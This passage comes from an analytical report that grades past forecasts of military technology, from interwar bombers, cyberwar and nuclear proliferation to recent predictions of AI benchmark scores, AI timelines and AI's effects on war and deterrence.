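Recent warnings focus more on states' motives. Brewer and colleagues credited treaties, American security commitments, and penalties such as sanctions with keeping the number of nuclear states at nine. They expected all three to weaken over the 10 to 20 years after 2020, because allies were losing trust in the United States, countries were finding ways around sanctions, and rivalry with Russia and China made cooperation harder. They examined South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as possible future nuclear states.

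This reasoning avoids the old mistake of counting reactors and engineers. However, all seven trends that Brewer and colleagues identify make nuclear spread more likely or harder to stop. In Squassoni's collection, Ankit Panda writes that new technologies will make it harder for a newcomer to build a nuclear force that can survive an attack, which might have the opposite effect. Brewer and colleagues also chose not to predict how many nuclear states there will be, so nobody will be able to score their warning in 2040.

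A base rate can supply the missing number, but it depends on the period chosen. Six countries built their first nuclear weapons in the 63 years after Kennedy's warning: China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next ten years is about 63%. Only North Korea has done so in the 36 years since the start of 1991, which gives a chance of about 25%. The lower figure is the better starting point if the barriers that have held since the Cold War remain in place, but Brewer and colleagues doubt that they will.

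## How forecasts about new military technology turned out

People who forecast the spread of nuclear weapons were dealing with a weapon that already existed. Forecasters of a new technology have to predict both whether anyone will manage to build it and whether it will then decide wars. In 1932, aircraft could already bomb cities, but nobody knew whether bombing could make a nation give up. Forecasters have a fairly good record of predicting whether a technology will be built, at least for computers and sensors. Their record of predicting whether it will decide wars looks much worse, though most of the evidence comes from a few famous cases.

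### Whether the technology arrived

The most encouraging results come from Kott and Perconti (2018), two managers at the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they collected forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. Their sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of a US Army project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel by an army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements from these sources, including a forecast that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

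Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army judged the statements in their own fields, making 637 assessments in total. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically advanced country had fully tested a working system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. The system did not have to be common or to have affected a war. Assessors could give partial marks. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view instead of averaging, and gave extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best.

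The forecasts scored 0.76 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy varied a great deal by subject.

| Subject of the forecast | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensors and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in view | 0.50 |

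The 38 statements about information (the top three rows) averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical effects averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, or about 3.5% of the time if half-right statements count as wrong. Both calculations assume the statements are independent, but several overlap. For example, three describe commanders looking at or clicking on the same kind of digital map.

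The 76% figure covers forecasts about equipment for land warfare and none about strategic weapons. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air operations, and questions of strategy. They also dropped statements too vague to assess, which removed some of the forecasts most likely to fail.

They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that if an author wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 provided research went well, they recorded a prediction that it would be. This is unfair to cautious authors such as O'Hanlon, who discussed his uncertainties at length. It also makes calibration impossible to measure, because nobody can tell whether the forecasters were 60% or 95% confident.

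The study also did not compare the forecasts with a simple baseline. Only five of the 81 statements predicted that something would not arrive or would not improve, so the score of 0.76 is close to the share of technologies that arrived among those that writers in the 1990s chose to mention. It doesn't show whether the writers could tell which technologies would arrive. Some of the statements were also very easy, such as the prediction that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield.

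Kott and Perconti are most concerned about technologies that no one predicted, which their method cannot count. They consider failing to foresee a weapon just as serious as predicting one that never appears, because it can leave a country open to a catastrophic surprise.

### Why other studies found lower accuracy

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" to appear by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight judges graded each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% passed, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The judges gave some of their best marks to the forecasts that businesses everywhere would use computers and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes. They gave some of their worst to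 the forecasts of human hibernation and of a cheap, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these forecasts. If they meant they expected that share to come true, they were hugely overconfident, as Muehlhauser concludes. Giving each forecast a 90% chance when only 45% came true would result in a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance.

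*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test. A forecast had to give a date, and the event had to happen within 30% of the forecast period before or after that date. For example, a 20-year forecast made in 2000 would succeed only if the technology appeared between 2014 and 2026. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer-range forecasts.

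Open Philanthropy then commissioned one of the same researchers to study forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used the same 30% rule to check 435 of them, on subjects from population to energy. Of the 128 about technology, 37% succeeded.

| Study | Technology forecasts | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for 2020 | A working system exists somewhere by the deadline | 76% |
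| Albright | 100, for 2000 | Judges consider the forecast good and timely | About 45% |
| Mullins | 128, ten or more years ahead | Date correct to within 30% of the forecast period | 37% |
| Fye and colleagues | Those more than ten years ahead | Date correct to within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |

Different tests explain part of the gap between 76% and 14%. A system expected in 2020 that appeared in 2005 passes Kott and Perconti's test, but a 20-year forecast that is off by the same 15 years fails the 30% rule. Fye and colleagues found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Kott and Perconti mostly asked whether something would happen.

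The test cannot explain why Mullins found a success rate more than twice as high as the earlier study did using the same rule. The two studies drew on different documents, so a success rate may depend heavily on which old forecasts a researcher collects. In Mullins' study, for instance, forecasts that extrapolated trends succeeded 48% of the time and expert judgement only 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report. That report predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka, a weapon of that kind, had existed since 1942.

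Mullins also found that longer-range forecasts were no less accurate, with accuracy of 34% at ten years and 36% beyond twenty. The 30% rule may hide a decline, because it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. Both studies compared their forecasts with random guesses, a comparison Open Philanthropy does not find convincing.

### Why computers were easier to forecast

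About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were correct, but in each of the other fields, fewer than about half were. Nokia's summary of Albright's paper lists defence among the weaker fields. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but their data did not explain why.

Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. But other technologies have steady trends too. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, compared weapons from the longbow to the modern tank by how much energy each could direct at a target in a given time, relative to the weapon's weight. This measure has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s.

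The speed of the trend may matter as much as its steadiness. Suppose a forecaster underestimates the performance a new system will need by a factor of four. Performance then has to double two more times, which delays the system by 30 years at Kott's rate for weapons. The number of transistors on a chip rose from roughly 10 million in 2000 to over a billion in 2015, doubling about every 2.3 years. At that rate, the same mistake delays the system by less than five years, and a 20-year forecast with some slack can still come true.

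This reasoning suggests that forecasters will find it easier to predict what military software can do than when the vehicles, batteries and missiles it controls will improve. The reasoning applies only while the fast trend lasts.

### O'Hanlon's 29 forecasts

O'Hanlon's book supplied more of Kott and Perconti's statements than any other source, and he later assessed his own forecasts. He doubted the "revolution in military affairs" that many American strategists expected in the 1990s. They thought that other military technologies were starting to improve as fast as computers, and some wanted to cut overseas deployments and combat forces to pay for new weapons. O'Hanlon divided military technology into 29 categories and used basic physics, research papers and interviews at weapons laboratories to judge how far each would advance between 2000 and 2020.

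O'Hanlon used three grades. "Moderate" progress meant an improvement of up to a few tens of per cent, and "high" meant roughly 50 to 100%. "Revolutionary" meant that armed forces could do important things on the battlefield that they could not attempt before. The table shows how he regraded the categories in 2018 in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*.

| Forecast made in 2000 | Categories | Verdict in 2018 |
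|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | Both unchanged (computer hardware and software) |
| High | 8 | Seven lowered to moderate, robotics raised to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 unchanged, radar and missiles raised to high |

O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus for his forecasts. By his own table, 19 of his 29 ratings were right, but rating every category "moderate" would have got 24 right. All eight of his "high" ratings were wrong. He expected too much of chemical and biological sensors, radio and laser communications, radio-frequency weapons, nonlethal weapons and biological weapons.

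Whether O'Hanlon did worse than this baseline depends on how much large errors matter. He made ten errors of one grade each, for a total of ten. The baseline would have been off by two grades each on computer hardware, software and robotics, and by one each on radar and missiles, for a total of eight. If each error is squared, as in a Brier score, O'Hanlon does better, with 10 points against 14. He also identified two of the three technologies that changed most, the ones a defence ministry would most want to know about, while the baseline would have missed all three.

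O'Hanlon was also right that there would be no general revolution. He rejected a popular 1990s prediction that new sensors would make the oceans "transparent", because light and radio waves penetrate at most 100 to 200 metres of water and sonar already seemed to have matured. In 2018 he found that hunting submarines was still about as hard as before. In 2006, for example, a Chinese submarine surfaced about five miles from an American aircraft carrier that had not detected it.

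This is a useful precedent for claim (b), that AI alters existing strategic weapons, because forecasters are now making the same prediction again on the basis of AI. One failure over twenty years should lower confidence in the prediction, but it doesn't disprove it. O'Hanlon's argument was about individual sensors, whereas Bracken expects AI to combine weak clues from many sources. O'Hanlon admits he was worst at foreseeing what happens when people combine technologies.

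The robotics forecast went wrong partly because, although the forecaster expected better computers, he did not foresee how much they could do once engineers made them small and cheap enough to put in drones. The wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 also gave the US military urgent reasons to use drones, such as the need to hunt for members of al-Qaida without risking pilots.

His other large miss was the vulnerability of computers to attack, which he thinks may be the most consequential development of the period. It was not one of his 29 categories because it was a weakness that came with progress in computers, a technology he had graded correctly. Armed forces put computers into almost everything they owned and for years gave little thought to how an enemy might exploit them. In the 1990s people knew that computers were vulnerable, but they often worried more about passing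 problems such as the Y2K bug, which threatened to make older systems fail at the start of 2000.

The size of this weakness is uncertain. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that in a full-scale war with an equal opponent, American guns and missiles might not fire, or might hit American troops. O'Hanlon points out that only a war between major powers could show whether this is true. He has since used the same method to forecast military technology for 2020 to 2040.

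### Bombers between the wars

A weapon can work as its inventors promised without having the effect they expected. Giulio Douhet's *The Command of the Air*, first published in 1921, is the best-known argument for winning wars by bombing alone. Douhet believed that an independent air force could break up an enemy's whole society in less than a week, whatever the armies and navies did. In passages quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he argued that if bombs destroyed one workshop in a factory, the workers would scatter and production would stop, even if few people died. He also predicted that twenty tons of explosive, incendiary and gas bombs would devastate a city centre within minutes, and that terror would then spread through the nation and quickly break its resistance.

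The British politician Stanley Baldwin made the idea famous on 10 November 1932, when he told the House of Commons in a debate on disarmament that "the bomber will always get through". He also said that any town near an enemy airfield could be bombed within five minutes of the start of a war, and that the question was whose morale the bombing would shatter first (The History of the Twentieth Century, *The Bomber Will Always Get Through*, 2022). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) describes the speech as one of the most misunderstood in history.

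Hardly anyone in Parliament seems to have disputed the prediction. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate in which Baldwin used it to argue that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while the Labour opposition used it to argue that building them was futile. British scientists began developing radar in secret in 1935. According to Hansard's *Air Defence*, a member asked in March 1936 whether there was still no effective defence against bombers. Baldwin, by then Prime Minister, mentioned only "valuable progress" and said it would not be in the public interest to give details. Outsiders therefore could not know that the main reason for the forecast was weakening.

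The Second World War confirmed only some of the predictions about bombers. As expected, they could reach cities and destroy large parts of them. The prediction that nothing could stop them was half right. Radar and fighters defeated the German daylight offensive against Britain in 1940, but most night bombers still got through. British planners estimated in 1937 that a German air offensive could kill 600,000 people in 60 days, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire war. The prediction that bombing would break civilian morale also failed, and Britain did not surrender.

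Germany endured far heavier attacks. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official inquiry after the war, found that bombing depressed German morale but that people kept working efficiently as long as they had the means, partly because they lived in a police state. German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944. Air & Space Forces Magazine also concludes that bombers did massive damage without breaking the people's will.

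The survey nevertheless called Allied air power decisive in the war in western Europe, mainly because of attacks on fuel and transport. Output of aviation fuel from Germany's synthetic plants fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. Bombing did threaten Germany's ability to wage war, but only after more than four years of fighting, and after Allied fighters had worn down the German air force. Douhet had expected bombers to make such a struggle short and everything else unnecessary. Since the Allies had to win that struggle first, it is doubtful whether even the bomber of 1944 counts as a strategic weapon.

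Neither side dropped poison gas on the other's cities, so nobody tested Douhet's exact scenario. But the Allies dropped about 2.7 million tons of other bombs on Europe, and Douhet had expected 20 tons to be enough to wreck the heart of a city.

The atomic bomb makes Douhet's forecast even harder to judge. In August 1945, 24 years after his book appeared, a single aircraft could destroy a city. A 1921 prediction that aircraft would be able to threaten a nation's survival by 1950, without first beating its army, would have been right because of a weapon Douhet did not foresee, but wrong if the deadline had been 1940. A forecast that AI will become a strategic weapon could likewise fail for one generation of systems and come true through a later one, so a single deadline doesn't fully describe what the forecaster believes.

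### Cyberwar

The word "cyberwar" became well known through *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, a 1993 article by John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND. They used it mainly to mean fighting by knowing more than the enemy, which included disrupting the enemy's communications and protecting one's own, rather than attacking power stations. They suggested that cyberwar might be to the twenty-first century what blitzkrieg, the fast armoured warfare of 1939–1941, had been to the twentieth.

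Later warnings focused on civilian infrastructure. In October 2012, US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He gave no date or probability, so his warning can't be scored.

Thomas Rid, then at King's College London, took the opposite view in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article that he expanded into a book. Rid argued that an act of war must be potentially violent, be a means of forcing an opponent to do something, and serve a political purpose. No known cyber attack met all three conditions. Those with political aims were more sophisticated versions of sabotage, espionage and subversion, and he expected this to continue.

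One forecast from the period did have a deadline. For *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014), Pew Research Center asked technology specialists whether, by 2025, a major cyber attack would have done widespread damage to a country's security and its ability to defend itself and its people. To count, the attack had to cause significant loss of life or losses in the tens of billions of dollars. Of the 1,642 people who answered, 61% said yes.

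No publicly known attack clearly met that description by the end of 2025. The closest candidate is probably NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017. The US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion across many countries, but no state lost its capacity to defend itself. If "no" is the right answer and each reply counts as a forecast of 0% or 100%, the respondents' average Brier score was 0.61. That is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%, which the survey did not allow.

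The result is weak evidence about experts in general, because Pew invited people to take part rather than drawing a random sample. Some respondents seem to have answered a different question. One who voted "yes" wrote that he was predicting only the risk of a major attack causing widespread harm, not that one would have happened. Others thought major attacks had already happened and cited Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. The question would have failed Howard's clairvoyance test, since respondents disagreed about what counted as a major attack.

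People who expected a disaster pointed out that power, finance and defence all depended on an internet that nobody had designed for security. The sceptics thought that defences would keep improving, that states would fear retaliation, and that people who profit from fear were exaggerating the danger. Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist at SRI International, expected the damage to reach billions but to grow so gradually that companies would accept it as another cost. His forecast has described the following decade better than the forecast of a sudden disaster.

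Russia's war against Ukraine has been the most demanding test so far. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers restored it within hours. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the full-scale invasion began, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian armed forces used. Ukraine lost some communications but kept fighting. In December 2023 an attack on the country's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers, interrupted service for days.

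Russia relied mainly on missiles and drones when it tried to black out Ukrainian cities. President Zelensky said in October 2022 that these had destroyed 30% of Ukraine's power stations in little more than a week. No Russian cyber attack came close to leaving half of Ukraine's households without power for 14 days, the threshold in the blackout question for claim (a).

So far, the record favours Rid over Panetta. But Rid's argument depends partly on his definition of war. A nonviolent hack that shut down a country's power grid for a month might not be an act of war in Rid's sense, but it would clearly threaten the country's ability to fight. Ukraine is also a single case. It had eight years of experience with Russian hacking and a great deal of foreign help, and Russia may have spared some networks because it expected to occupy the country quickly. Finally, the record runs only to the end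 of 2025, before the AI-assisted attacks of 2026.

Arquilla and Ronfeldt's original idea has done better than the version that officials made famous. Both armies in Ukraine use drones, satellites and digital networks to find targets and strike them within minutes, and constantly try to jam each other's signals. But since late 2022 the front has moved slowly, unlike in a blitzkrieg, because each side can see and hit forces that gather for an attack. Anyone who correctly foresaw these capabilities in 1993 but expected them to bring quick victories was wrong about the outcome.

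### Whether arrival was easier to predict than effect

The best direct comparison is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which covers technology in general rather than weapons in particular. It checked predictions that Americans had made about new technologies and their consequences. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and predictions about consequences were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies. Specialists in a field did no better than anyone else. By contrast, the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study did have an advantage, but they were judging which countries would acquire a known weapon.

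One reason for the difference is that forecasters can often learn about a new weapon years in advance by asking what laboratories are working on. O'Hanlon explains that major weapons take about twenty years to develop, so the F-35 fighter, the Virginia-class submarine and the Gerald Ford aircraft carrier were already in research or at the prototype stage by 2000. Forecasters in 1932 could not have learned from any laboratory how Londoners would behave under bombing, or how quickly Britain would develop radar.

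A decisive effect also requires more than the technology's arrival. The technology must be widely adopted and used in a major war, and the enemy must lack a good answer to it. If arrival has a 76% chance and each later step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 26%. A forecaster who knows a lot about the first step but guesses at the others will still forecast the effect badly.

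The gap between Kott and Perconti's 76% and the failures of Douhet and Panetta is nevertheless smaller than it looks, because the forecasts faced different tests. One experimental system anywhere in the world was enough to confirm a forecast that a technology would arrive, whereas the predictions about bombing and cyberwar required a nation to collapse or suffer a catastrophe. The 76% would have been lower if most armies had to be using the technology, and Douhet would have passed if bombers only had to seriously damage a country's war effort.

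People also remember predictions because they failed. Kott mentions two famous ones. The engineer Vannevar Bush said in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years, and Thomas Watson of IBM is said to have predicted in 1943 that the world would need about five computers. Both are about the arrival of a technology, so forecasts of that kind have famous failures too. Bush's prediction may not have failed, since the Soviet Union first tested such a missile 12 years later, and some people would count 12 years as many.

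A commenter in *Futurism's Track Record*, an online forum discussion, warns that anyone who doesn't choose old predictions systematically may study only forecasters who were right or spectacularly wrong. For example, if 40 of 100 predictions that a new technology will decide wars come true, but historians are five times as likely to write about a failed prediction as a successful one, only about 12% of the predictions that readers encounter will have come true.

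Accurate forecasts are easy to overlook when they are not memorable. O'Hanlon predicted the effects of new technology, saying that it would not transform warfare by 2020. He was broadly right, but his forecast had no phrase as memorable as Baldwin's. Kott and Perconti also found many forecasts of how armies would fight in 2020. They thought a number of these were exceptionally prescient, but left them out because they were studying only the technology. Nobody has graded those forecasts, although they came from the same authors and had the same deadline as the 81 that scored 0.76.

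## How forecasts about AI have done so far

With AI, as with older technologies, it is easier to check whether a predicted capability arrived than whether it changed war. Researchers give new AI systems standard tests, called benchmarks, and publish the scores, so forecasts of those scores can be checked soon after they are made. Forecasts about AI's military effects are fewer and vaguer, and the main ones extend to 2040.

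### The 2022 tournament

The tournament that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues organised, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and climate change. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that events had settled by mid-2025. Overall, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems went on to achieve, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

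| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But the same general improvement in language models was behind all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The olympiad question was also scored only because AI succeeded early. Forecasters had to predict the year AI would win gold, so the question would have stayed open if AI had failed in 2025.

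Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than there was. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. In these examples the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may be part of the reason the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

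Participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individually they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

The institute also found that people's forecasting accuracy over three years had almost no relationship to their views of the risks up to 2100. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. A government therefore can't use these scores to decide whose view of AI's long-term dangers to trust. The test was limited because it pooled questions about AI with questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and a person could be good at forecasting one subject and poor at another. More questions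 can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts by people who follow AI closely

Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Progress on the MATH benchmark was far faster than either AI experts or superforecasters had thought likely. By the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

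The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute asked the first questions in the summer of 2025 and published a white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that November. Few of the questions have reached their deadlines, but AI has already reached the levels given in several of the median forecasts.

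In late 2025, experts forecast the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test set had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the post pointed out, so GPT-5.2 solved five when the experts had expected about two in 2026, a difference of only about three problems.

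Forecasters also predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In spring 2026 the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on this measure, expecting AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts forecast.

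The largest surprise was in mathematics. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A 60% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is fairly good. But if the yearly chance were constant, 60% by 2040 would imply only about a 6% chance in the first year, so the forecast was much less accurate about timing than the score suggests. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

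These early results may make forecasters look more pessimistic than they will turn out to be, because only a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong before its deadline. The fairest comparison therefore uses a set of forecasts in which every question's deadline has passed.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey by the AI Digest, which 421 people answered at about the start of 2025. The AI Digest recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

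| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
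| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. It was much less accurate about outcomes outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly double the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what the group predicted. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

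### *AI 2027* and an earlier timetable

The researcher Ajeya Cotra made the best-known long-range AI forecast of the early 2020s. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons such as the power of the human brain, and how fast the supply of effective computing power was growing. She calculated that the supply would be large enough in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that her premises have held up remarkably well but that the date now looks about twenty years too late. It is generally agreed that AGI has not arrived, so this compares her forecast with newer ones, not with an outcome. The gap still shows how sensitive the method is to the assumed growth rate. If AGI needs a trillion times the effective computing power available in 2020, reaching that level takes 40 years if the supply doubles every year,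 but 20 if it doubles every six months.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a much more detailed timetable. It describes AI automating all coding in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. The project called it a scenario but included dated predictions so that it could grade its own accuracy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project estimated that progress on its quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged within each category before averaging across categories. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75%.

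Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule, though some were easy. One exception, which bears directly on the argument for a decisive advantage, is the leading American company's lead over its competitors. The scenario puts it at three to nine months, but the writers thought the real lead in early 2026 was two months at most.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised their estimate of the pace of AI progress to 70–90% of that in the *AI 2027* scenario. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research sooner than the scenario had predicted. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up,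 which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

The same authors were therefore too optimistic about a coding benchmark and too pessimistic about the mechanism that matters most to people who expect sudden change. The evidence on the mechanism is weaker because the speed-up is an estimate for one company, not a published score like the benchmark's. METR said it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

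*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent tally of the scenario's 53 predictions, is harder to interpret. By April 2026 it rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track and only four as behind, but its compiler also writes that most of the predictions about capabilities are running late. It labels 13 others "emerging", which could mean almost anything between on track and behind.

### Forecasts of AI's military effects

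Three forecasts from 2017 and 2018 deal directly with war and deterrence. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote theirs for Harvard University in 2017 (Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*). Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* in 2018, looking ahead to 2040. O'Hanlon, in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, applied the method of his earlier book to the next two decades. Neither of the forecasts with a deadline has reached its halfway point, since about eight of Geist and Lohn's 22 years have passed and about seven of O'Hanlon's 20. The table adds a more recent prediction from State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*

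| Forecast | Prediction | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Chan | Armed forces will be unable to resist AI | They use it for office work and targeting | Right so far |
| Allen and Chan | AI's effect on war could rival that of nuclear weapons | No agreed way to compare them | Too vague |
| Geist and Lohn | AI could weaken nuclear stability by 2040 | Much concern, but no nuclear power is publicly known to have moved its forces because of AI | Too early, and partly too vague |
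| O'Hanlon | Military technology may change faster than in 2000–2020 | Drones and AI have spread quickly | Plausible, but too early |
| O'Hanlon | Deeply submerged submarines stay hard to find at long range | No publicly known breakthrough | Right so far |
| State of AI | An AI cyber attack will trigger the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security | An AI-run attack in 2025, but no emergency debate found | Not yet |

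Allen told Wired that some technologies are "so powerful as to be irresistible" and that armed forces had concluded AI was one of them. Simonite (2017), who wrote the article, compared AI with military aircraft, which the great powers banned in 1899 for only five years. The prediction that militaries would want AI was sound, judging by the Pentagon's rapid adoption of chatbots and the chatbots' reported use for targeting in the war with Iran.

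The comparison with nuclear weapons can't be scored because "could rival" specifies neither a date nor a measure. A reader could count the drones in Ukraine as confirmation, or object that no AI system yet lets a state destroy an enemy's cities in an hour.

Geist and Lohn drew on workshops with experts on AI and nuclear security. They discussed two uses in particular, tracking an enemy's missile launchers and advising leaders on whether to escalate a war. They thought AI could strain nuclear stability "even with only modest rates of technical progress". Progress has been much faster than that, so if nuclear deterrence is as stable in 2040 as it was in 2018, their concern will look exaggerated. They could still say they described only a potential danger. They also stressed that what rivals believe about AI may matter as much as what it can do, and such beliefs are hard for outsiders to check.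 The Metaculus forecasts on nuclear command and control are more precise, but they cannot resolve as "no" before 2038.

O'Hanlon kept his 29 categories of technology and added ten, including AI, offensive cyber operations and quantum computing. He expected change over the next two decades to be perhaps "faster and more consequential" than over the previous two, mainly because of computers, and he thought a military revolution was entirely possible. This forecast is more dramatic than his earlier one, but also more hedged.

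O'Hanlon's forecast about submarines is the most useful of the group for testing claim (b), that AI alters existing strategic weapons. He accepted that better signal processing might let low-frequency sonar detect some objects about ten times further away, but the published results were about shoals of fish. Detecting a submarine's wake was the only other method that might work at long range, and a submarine can make that harder by going deeper and changing direction often. Submarines have also become quieter. O'Hanlon will clearly have been wrong if AI causes a navy to lose confidence in its submarines before 2040. Seven years without a report of this are only weak evidence that he is right, because navies keep submarine tracking secret.

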